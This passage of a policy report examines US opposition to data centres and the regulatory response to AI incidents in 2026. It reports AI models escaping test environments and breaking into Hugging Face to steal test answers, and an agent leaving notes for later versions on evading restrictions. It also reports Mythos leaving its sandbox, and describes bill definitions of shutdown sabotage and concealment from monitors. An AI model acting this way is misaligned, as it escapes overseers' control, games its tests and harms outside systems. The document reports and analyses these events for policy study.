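Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, has tracked the opposition since 2023. Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that the motives were largely local, commonly concerns about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Egan, writing for the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources, also saw more "not in my backyard" feeling than hostility to technology. Hardly any of this concerns the risks that AI strategy writers discuss, and a data centre would use as much water even if its AI were perfectly safe.

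Opponents most often cite electricity bills. A large site can draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and the local utility may need new lines and power stations to supply it. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost of such improvements doesn't go to the developer: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

Clayton Tucker, who in November 2026 became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water supplies, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Texans also resented the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, said in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that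 rural people linked this money to their schools closing.

Residents also object to secrecy. Companies have often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents might learn of a project only after their council had discussed it for months. Amazon's cloud business and Google have begun to drop these agreements.

These complaints are consistent with Social Change Lab's British trial, in which environmental harm moved people to act far more than the risk of human extinction did. Residents could see the site and knew which council would decide on it.

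### Who organised, and with what powers

Data Center Watch counted at least 142 activist groups in 24 states in its early report, 396 groups at the end of 2025, and 833 in 49 states by the end of March 2026. Many were probably very small. But Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) says communities have learned an "opposition playbook", and statewide and national organisations concerned with energy, water and land had begun to join them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years before the 2026 elections.

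Conserve Ohio, a grassroots movement with supporters in both parties, wants to restrict "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. In November 2026 it supported ten cities and villages that were voting on changes to their charters, and all ten votes succeeded. Some of Ohio's measures targeted a particular project, while others came from places that had no project yet but had seen what happened to their neighbours.

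Groups like this rarely need a new law, because American local government already gives them several ways to stop a building:

- A council can refuse to rezone the land, or declare a moratorium, which is a temporary ban on new projects.
- Voters can overturn a rezoning decision, write a ban into a city charter, or remove officials who supported a project.
- In some states, voters elect the commission that regulates electricity companies. Georgia's Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, after campaigns about electricity bills, and took control for the first time since 1996.
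- A state can withhold permits for air pollution or water use, or end a tax exemption.

Opponents can also go to court over an approval, and a lawsuit may delay construction even if they lose it.

Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria on data centres in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to adopt one. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) compares the positions of 20 candidates for governor. Nine wanted to pause construction and eleven wanted to attach conditions to it, and each group contained about as many Republicans as Democrats. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed a moratorium, but he changed his mind under pressure from his Republican opponent and won.

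### Two Ohio towns and the state of Texas

On 3 November 2026, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed Meta's plan to build a $1 billion data centre there, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The data centre could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. Piqua has about 20,000 people, so that is 70 kilowatts per resident, while an average American home uses a little over one. The recall doesn't by itself cancel the project, so Meta could still build if it kept its approvals, but it would have to deal with new officials who knew their predecessors had been recalled for backing it.

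Voters in Sunbury, also in Ohio, passed a ballot measure with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Five days before the election, EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) had warned that the measure could put Amazon's planned $2 billion project at risk.

The largest dispute was in Texas, which Barkin and colleagues expected to provide close to 30 per cent of the data centre capacity that the United States adds in 2028. It unfolded in steps over a few months:

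| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | An audit began of the projects waiting to connect to the state's grid |
| 21 September | Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking re-election, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits |
| 3 November | Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium |
| 10 December | The grid operator's target date for reporting on its audit |
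| 12 January to 31 May 2027 | The legislature's regular session |

Hinojosa wanted the moratorium to last until the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The freeze will have lasted about eight months if it continues through the session, or almost a year if it continues until new laws take effect in late summer. Abbott stopped permits across the state, which no single town in Texas could have done, six weeks before he lost the election. So the prospect of an election was enough to move a governor who had overseen the boom.

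### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Several firms count the local opposition's successes, but they define success differently. The strictest figure for 2025 comes from Heatmap Pro, a data service that counts only cancellations. It found that 25 projects were cancelled after local opposition that year, up from six in 2024 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Data Center Watch counts both blocked and delayed projects, so its totals are much larger. *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports its total for 2025, and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives its figures for the second quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports the firm Relae's count of projects stopped by community pressure in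 the third quarter.

| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 projects, at least 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
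| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |

The rows shouldn't be added together, because a project that opponents delayed in March and blocked in May could appear twice in Data Center Watch's figures. The dollar values are planned investment, not money already spent. Delays also make up much of the total. Data Center Watch's early report, which listed blocked and delayed projects separately, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the same proportions held in the first quarter of 2026, they would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion.

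Relae's count is the most informative about how projects end. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Some of those five might have failed without any opposition, because their developers may also have had trouble finding electricity or money. The total of 16 was more than double the seven that Relae counted in the same months of 2025.

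Local moratoria spread quickly in the middle of 2026. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* counts 42 local bans in 58 days in June and July. By October there were more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. With only three projects delayed, the number of bans appears to be a poor measure of how much construction they prevent.

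### Do data centres raise other people's bills?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said after the November elections that communities that refuse data centres could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. He also said data centres encourage investment in American manufacturing. The argument about revenue is the better one for a town, since the factories may be in another state. The sales tax exemption in Texas doesn't refute it, because the state bears that cost, and a county can still collect property tax unless it waives that too. Jobs are a weaker argument, because a data centre needs many workers during construction but few afterwards.

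Supporters can also make a reasonable case that data centres lower bills. Suppose a utility spends F a year on power stations and lines and sells Q megawatt-hours of electricity. Each megawatt-hour then has to carry F/Q of the cost. A data centre buys a further D megawatt-hours, and serving it costs the utility a further K a year. If all customers pay the same rate, the charge becomes

(F + K)/(Q + D),

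which is lower than before whenever K/D is less than F/Q.

With F at $1 billion and Q at 10 million megawatt-hours, the charge starts at $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that draws about 570 megawatts all year would buy another 5 million megawatt-hours. If the utility can serve it for $300 million a year, largely with equipment it already has, everyone's charge falls to about $87. If the utility needs new lines and power stations that bring the added cost to $800 million a year, the charge rises to $120. In the worst case for residents, the utility builds all of this, the data centre never opens, and their charge rises to $180.

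This leaves out the price of the electricity itself, which can rise when demand grows faster than supply. Goldman Sachs estimated in a note that data centres accounted for more than a third of the growth in American electricity demand in 2026, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Goldman also expected them to increase demand for natural gas. These estimates don't show what happened to household bills, which depend on the local grid and on how regulators divide the costs.

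Regulators could settle much of the dispute by making the data centre pay all of K, the cost of the equipment, even if it closes early. Residents' charge for lines and power stations would then stay at $100 whatever the value of K. Barkin and colleagues expect developers to end up paying for the infrastructure they need, and Crowley was considering rules to protect customers and taxpayers in Wisconsin. Such rules might satisfy residents who care only about their bills, but they would not address objections to noise or water use. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment and so has little reason to understate the benefits of better engineering, notes that towns have rejected projects even after developers offered quieter designs and cooling systems that recycle their water.

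### The effect on AI development

Most of the projects that opponents stopped would have been small compared with total American data-centre capacity. Goldman forecast in October 2026 that this capacity would be 64 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Eastmoney's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026). The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 would have added about 7 per cent to that.

Local moratoria had affected even less. By October, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, had found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria but expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the relevant approval until the moratorium had expired. Towns that ban future projects often do so after a developer has its permits. The firm expected the United States to add 38 gigawatts in 2027 alone.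 Its customers include data-centre investors, but its reasons are specific enough for others to check.

Opposition is only one of several causes of delay. Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late because of shortages of power and grid equipment, as well as resistance from communities (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) was more optimistic about the following year. It listed 40 sites due in 2027 with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, most of them more than half built.

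When a town stops a project, the company can often build it somewhere else. Iceotope argues that the money "doesn't disappear, it relocates". This is probably true of a single town, so a local victory may slow AI very little while moving the noise and power lines to a place with fewer legal resources. But relocating gets harder as more places refuse, and a state can rule out thousands of potential sites at once. In October 2026, for example, Oregon stopped issuing air and water permits for data centres until July 2027.

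The November elections made further state restrictions more likely. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review of industrial projects. These results exaggerate the national mood somewhat, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised. But in an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor wanted tighter rules, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoria.

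The issue's effect on votes in the larger races is less clear. In the NBC poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while the Associated Press reported that data centres were not among most voters' top issues. Both can be true, since people may agree that an issue matters when asked about it but still put the cost of living first. Campaigns clearly thought the issue was worth raising, as they spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Democrats outspent Republicans on these by more than three to one. A network of political groups linked to the AI industry spent millions in races across the country, with little success.

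Companies and investors responded calmly. Two days after the elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centres and asked governments for clear rules. Goldman said states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. In a note three weeks after the elections, it still thought another 52 gigawatts could come online in 2028, but said policy changes might reduce the chance of even faster growth.

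Before the elections, SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 62 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. By a rough calculation, if every project in Texas slipped into 2029, about 44 gigawatts would remain, still more than the firm expected for 2027. States where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause accounted for about 30 of the 62 gigawatts. If all of that slipped, additions would fall to about 32 gigawatts and stop growing from year to year. Only a long pause across most of those states could cause this, because many projects already have some of their permits.

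### Could rising bills be the trigger?

The usual account of how AI comes to be regulated begins with an AI system causing harm or a scare. A forecaster who relied on it in 2024 would have had no reason to expect a movement against data centres in 49 states, or a Republican governor halting permits in Texas.

The chain also assumes that the public needs a new law. Advocates of a new law may wait years for a policy window, but opponents of a rezoning need only a majority on their local council, which can already refuse it and has a vote scheduled. Opposition can therefore become a rule within weeks. That rule covers only one town, which helps explain why opponents could win so often yet have so little effect on total construction.

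Electricity bills rise gradually and for several reasons, so they make a poor focusing event and don't fit well as the incident in the chain. They do reach almost everyone, and anger about them helped decide who controls Georgia's utility commission. But they can't explain why towns without a data centre banned data centres in advance, and they have nothing to do with ranchers' fears about water. Counting any unwelcome effect of the industry as an AI incident would make the chain as hard to test as the theory that BSE stood in for a GM disaster.

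The announcement of a nearby project is a better candidate. It has a date, affects identifiable people, and creates what Walsh called a suddenly imposed grievance, even without an accident such as a reactor meltdown. This version makes the checkable prediction that conflicts will start where companies apply to build. However, it doesn't fully explain the growth in opposition groups. Their number more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, while data centre capacity grew by less than 30 per cent over most of a year. Applications may have grown faster than capacity, but groups were also copying one another, and a town that had seen its neighbour win a vote needed less of a grievance to start its own campaign.

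## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had the kind of frightening but survivable accident that writers on warning shots had described for years. Models it was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

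Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The models reached some internal data and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public. OpenAI still called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

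Others called it a warning shot within a day. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, reported that some AI security experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure for regulation. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, said people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". The incident easily met attribution, one of the eight criteria that the MIRI-affiliated group had proposed for an effective warning shot, because OpenAI named its own models. An AI-assisted pandemic might well fail that criterion.

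But Hugging Face, the victim, did not become a campaigner as the parents in the chatbot cases had. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help, and Kahn and Forlini found that neither company was asking for more regulation. Delangue complained instead that the leading American models had refused to help analyse the attack, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. His staff had used a Chinese model, and he wanted wider access to open models without such restrictions.

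### Two bills that were already under way

On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the hack as evidence that the danger "is no longer theoretical".

The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out. The headline has the order slightly wrong, because the intrusion probably took place by the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. But the draft predates both companies' announcements and runs to fifteen pages, with procedures for audits and appeals, so the incident almost certainly didn't inspire it.

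The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules for the largest AI companies within 90 days. A company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down, and would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company could ask for reconsideration and then go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

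The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the details.

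| Developer | Who is in the tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over three years | Give a licensed outside body continuous access to unredacted records |

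An outside body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days at first, and for 90 days after a formal finding.

Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page forerunner of the bill on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the forerunner's main safety provisions borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and from one that the governor of Illinois was about to sign. LawAI reports that Trahan had joined Obernolte because of an earlier scare in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. That announcement, made three months before the hack, therefore helped to produce the FRONTIER Act.

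### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the incident?

Lieu and Moran said their bill dealt with the problems that the hack had caused. The text makes this doubtful. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
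- concealment by a system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend.

All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that the same event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

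The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs. A court might agree. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the court might instead accept a company's argument that its test was still running while the models were inside Hugging Face, since they were still trying to pass it.

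A second problem is that the bill applies to a company only if it offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. One of the two models had never been on sale. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July 2026, so on a literal reading it had earned nothing in 2025. The department could deal with this by reading the clause more broadly or by using its power to update which companies and systems the law covers, but it would have no power to update the definition of an incident.

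The exemption for tests is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. A short amendment could keep the exemption except for tests that affect somebody else's computers. But in late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still described the exemption as part of the bill.

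The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. Trahan's summary does make an exception for designed evaluations, but only in a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. OpenAI would probably have had to file a report. An emergency order is less likely, because the Secretary would have to find a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

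### Who acted, and what they asked for

Employees of AI companies published the first large joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. People outside the companies made most of the other demands.

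| Date in 2026 | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Policy groups supporting the AI Kill Switch Act | A guaranteed way to shut down the most powerful systems |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for international work on the tools needed to slow AI down, but no slowdown yet |
| 3 August | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general | OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could control them |
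| August to October | Irreplaceable and its partners | A freeze on AI development until the public and Congress had set rules |
| 3 September | Five sponsors of state laws on frontier AI | AI companies to agree at once on a pace that outsiders could verify |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders | A ban on superintelligence |

The employees stood to benefit from what they asked for. A company that slows down alone may lose to a rival, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, while a rule that binds everyone puts each company at much less of a disadvantage. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Anthropic had already made their argument in June, before the hack, when it wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately. The incident gave the argument a larger audience.

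The attorneys general came closest to compelling OpenAI to act. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists eleven kinds of record that OpenAI should preserve, including notes that an AI agent had apparently left for later versions of itself on how to get around the company's restrictions. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that all fifteen signers were Republicans. They could act without waiting for Congress because they suspected breaches of existing consumer protection and data privacy laws.

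Alabama acted on the letter three weeks later, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena for OpenAI's documents and called the incident an "AI lab leak" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena is binding, but it applies to one company and doesn't set rules for testing. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October did so over chatbots, so the older campaign against chatbots reached court before any case about the incident.

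In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) described the recent behaviour of AI agents as "a warning shot to us all" and asked AI companies to arrange a slowdown themselves. The five legislators had written the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. They did not want a voluntary agreement to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Five weeks earlier, in July, the companies' employees had asked the government for help in slowing down.

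The policy groups supported the AI Kill Switch Act for different reasons. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, compared it to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expected it to help American AI accelerate. Leahy, whose group wants to prevent human extinction, called it a step in the right direction but said there was more work to do. The sponsors' list of supporters included no labour union, parents' organisation or environmental group, although all three kinds were campaigning about AI in 2026.

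A broader group met in Washington on 15 September at the Pro-Human AI Assembly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists Trahan, Sanders and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former adviser, among those who appeared. Trahan said the FRONTIER Act should "just be the start", and wanted the Commerce Department to run AI safety publicly so that the security agencies would not conceal it. Sanders wanted a ban, and Bannon had opposed the 2025 freeze on state AI laws.

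A similarly mixed coalition had defeated that freeze, but its task was easier because senators could reject the freeze for different reasons. People who want a law have to agree on what it should contain, and a ban on superintelligence has little in common with a yearly audit.

### Why Congress had passed nothing by mid-September

President Trump was the largest obstacle. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had enormous power over AI companies.

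Events in June gave this last claim some support. Early that month, after Mythos had alarmed security officials and financial regulators, Trump signed an order that invited companies to let the government test their models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The ban was the strongest federal restriction on frontier AI that summer, and it came before the hack and without any public campaign. LawAI argued that such powers were legally questionable, because Congress had not designed them for AI, and that they gave the company no due process.

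Republican leaders in Congress were hardly more willing to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would let China take the lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not published it and wasn't sure it would advance. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax", but he too wanted industry to write the first rules.

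Preemption divided the people who wanted a law. The FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. It would have displaced the state rules that its forerunner had borrowed from. A supporter quoted in Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Two recent attempts at preemption had also failed in Congress. Republican leaders lost the vote on the 2025 freeze, and they failed to put a similar one into the annual defence bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* describes.

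There was also little time before the elections on 3 November. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a bill to get a vote, citing the short session and other priorities. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially" gone.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to approve an AI kill switch that companies would control and the government could not use. He thought this was the only bill that could pass quickly, though a single objection would block it under the unanimous consent procedure he chose. He considered a broader AI law impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before the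 Senate, including one from Sanders and one from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and none had a date for a vote.

The bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require the Energy Department to run a programme to test advanced AI. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally. A law could make the tests permanent, but the informal tests may have weakened the case for passing one, much as announced spending reduced demand for more spending in Wlezien's thermostat model.

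In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attention and the proposals were ready, but the politics were unfavourable, even though most Americans wanted more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from before the hack in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Trump and Johnson could ignore those Republican voters as long as few of them chose candidates based on this issue.

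### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won the House in November and would take control in January 2027. On 18 November they chose Lieu, the sponsor of the kill switch bill, as caucus chair, their fourth-highest position in the House, which meant he would help set the chamber's agenda. In September IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* had reported that Democrats were preparing a committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won. Lieu was one of two members leading that effort. Such a committee could make OpenAI produce records and witnesses even if the House passed no bill.

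The elections may also have changed the bargain over preemption. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act in which federal rules would override only less protective state laws. This met one of the main objections to the bill, but by late November she had not published a revised text. Lieu, who said he would reject any bill that capped what states could do, was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

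The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee when Broadband Breakfast described it in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it between the elections and the new year. If it didn't pass before that Congress ended in early January, it would expire and have to be reintroduced. Even with a House majority, Democrats would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump had given no sign of wanting a law.

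### Incidents that drew less attention

The July hack was neither the first serious AI hacking incident nor the most harmful. Digital Spirits' August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several others that Washington mostly ignored.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages. Congress responded with one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing, and interest had faded by the new year.

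From December 2025 to February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The breach was much worse than the Hugging Face incident by any ordinary measure, but it drew far less response in Washington.

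In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. This was a close precedent for the July incident, but Anthropic had reported it in a 244-page technical document.

Digital Spirits suggests that authority and presentation explain the difference. In July, OpenAI publicly called its incident unprecedented, whereas little-known security firms released the details of the Mexican attacks, and Anthropic never published a prominent, dedicated report on them. The July incident also made a better story, because a machine escaping from a laboratory is familiar from films. The essay concludes that people have to engineer warning shots by building ways to bring important incidents to officials' attention.

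This explains the Mexican case better than the Chinese one. Anthropic itself announced the Chinese campaign in detail, and newspapers covered it widely, so that case had both authority and presentation. Who was to blame may matter more. Human attackers were responsible in both of those cases, and the AI companies could say that criminals had misused their products. In July there was no human attacker, and OpenAI had set up the test. Iowa's attorney general can write to OpenAI about that but can do very little about Chinese intelligence.

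Timing probably helped too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the hack might not lead to regulation by itself but came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had broken out of tests and into outside systems, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August.

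When the essay appeared, the latest sign of a response was letters to OpenAI. On the day the attorneys general wrote to the company, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had also asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, for a briefing. If a warning shot "lands" when officials write letters, the July incident landed and the Mexican attacks did not, but if a legislature has to pass a rule, there was still no difference between the two in December.

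### People who had not heard of it

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI risk on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to scripted messages. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, although people in Washington had been discussing it for weeks.

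The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the hack. Many participants were horrified, and they now found risks plausible that had seemed like speculation before. Several mentioned films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*.

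In the first round, the participants supported all six policies that Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about distant dangers. The policies included government tests, incident reports, a kill switch and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured an international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

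Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups can't show what share of the country had heard of the hack. Engagious also changed more than one thing between rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, so the hack may not fully explain the better response. Engagious says its script against regulation contained many weak arguments, so a skilled opponent might have been more persuasive.

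Even so, the sessions are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which an incident alarms the public and that alarm leads to law. Attorneys general, legislators and company employees had responded to the hack while most of these voters knew nothing about it. The voters became alarmed when somebody told them about it, and the sessions gave them nothing to join.

### Has the warning failed?

By 5 December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, no federal statute had followed. A pessimist can argue that the warning has failed. OpenAI had admitted its role, nobody could blame a human attacker, two bipartisan bills were available within days, and polls already showed support for regulation. Few future incidents will have all these advantages. The next one may also seem more ordinary, as Gwern warned, since Anthropic and Meta have now reported similar cases. And although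 AI has become a major election issue, the fight that removed officials from office was about data centres, and it would look the same if no model had ever escaped.

The other reading is that it is too early to judge. The 1938 drug law came eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths, even though a bill was already pending. The same interval from 21 July would end in early April 2027. By then Lieu will have been in the House leadership for three months, and a new committee may have questioned OpenAI under oath. But about a hundred people had died in 1937 and the July hack killed nobody, so there is less reason to expect Congress to hurry.

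The wording of any law passed in 2027 would be better evidence of the incident's influence than its passage, because the sponsors of both House bills were working on them before they knew about the hack. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act with its exemption for tests intact, the incident may have affected the bill's timing but had little effect on its content. An amendment to cover models that escape from a test would be much harder to explain without the incident.

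## What the cases imply for forecasts of regulation

The table compares six conflicts over new technology, from the American drug deaths of 1937 to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Each delay is the time from the trigger to the rule.

| Case | Trigger | Organised beforehand | Drafted proposal | Main demands | Rule | Level of government | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | About 100 deaths from one medicine, 1937 | Women's organisations and FDA officials | A bill from 1933, without the later safety clause | Stronger powers over food, drugs and cosmetics | Most of the bill, plus proof of safety before sale | National | 8½ months |
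| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, 1979; Chernobyl, 1986 | Movements strong in West Germany, weak in France | German Social Democrats already moving towards a phase-out | Close plants and build no more | US operating rules, a Swiss moratorium, a German phase-out | National | 4 years in Switzerland, 16 in Germany |
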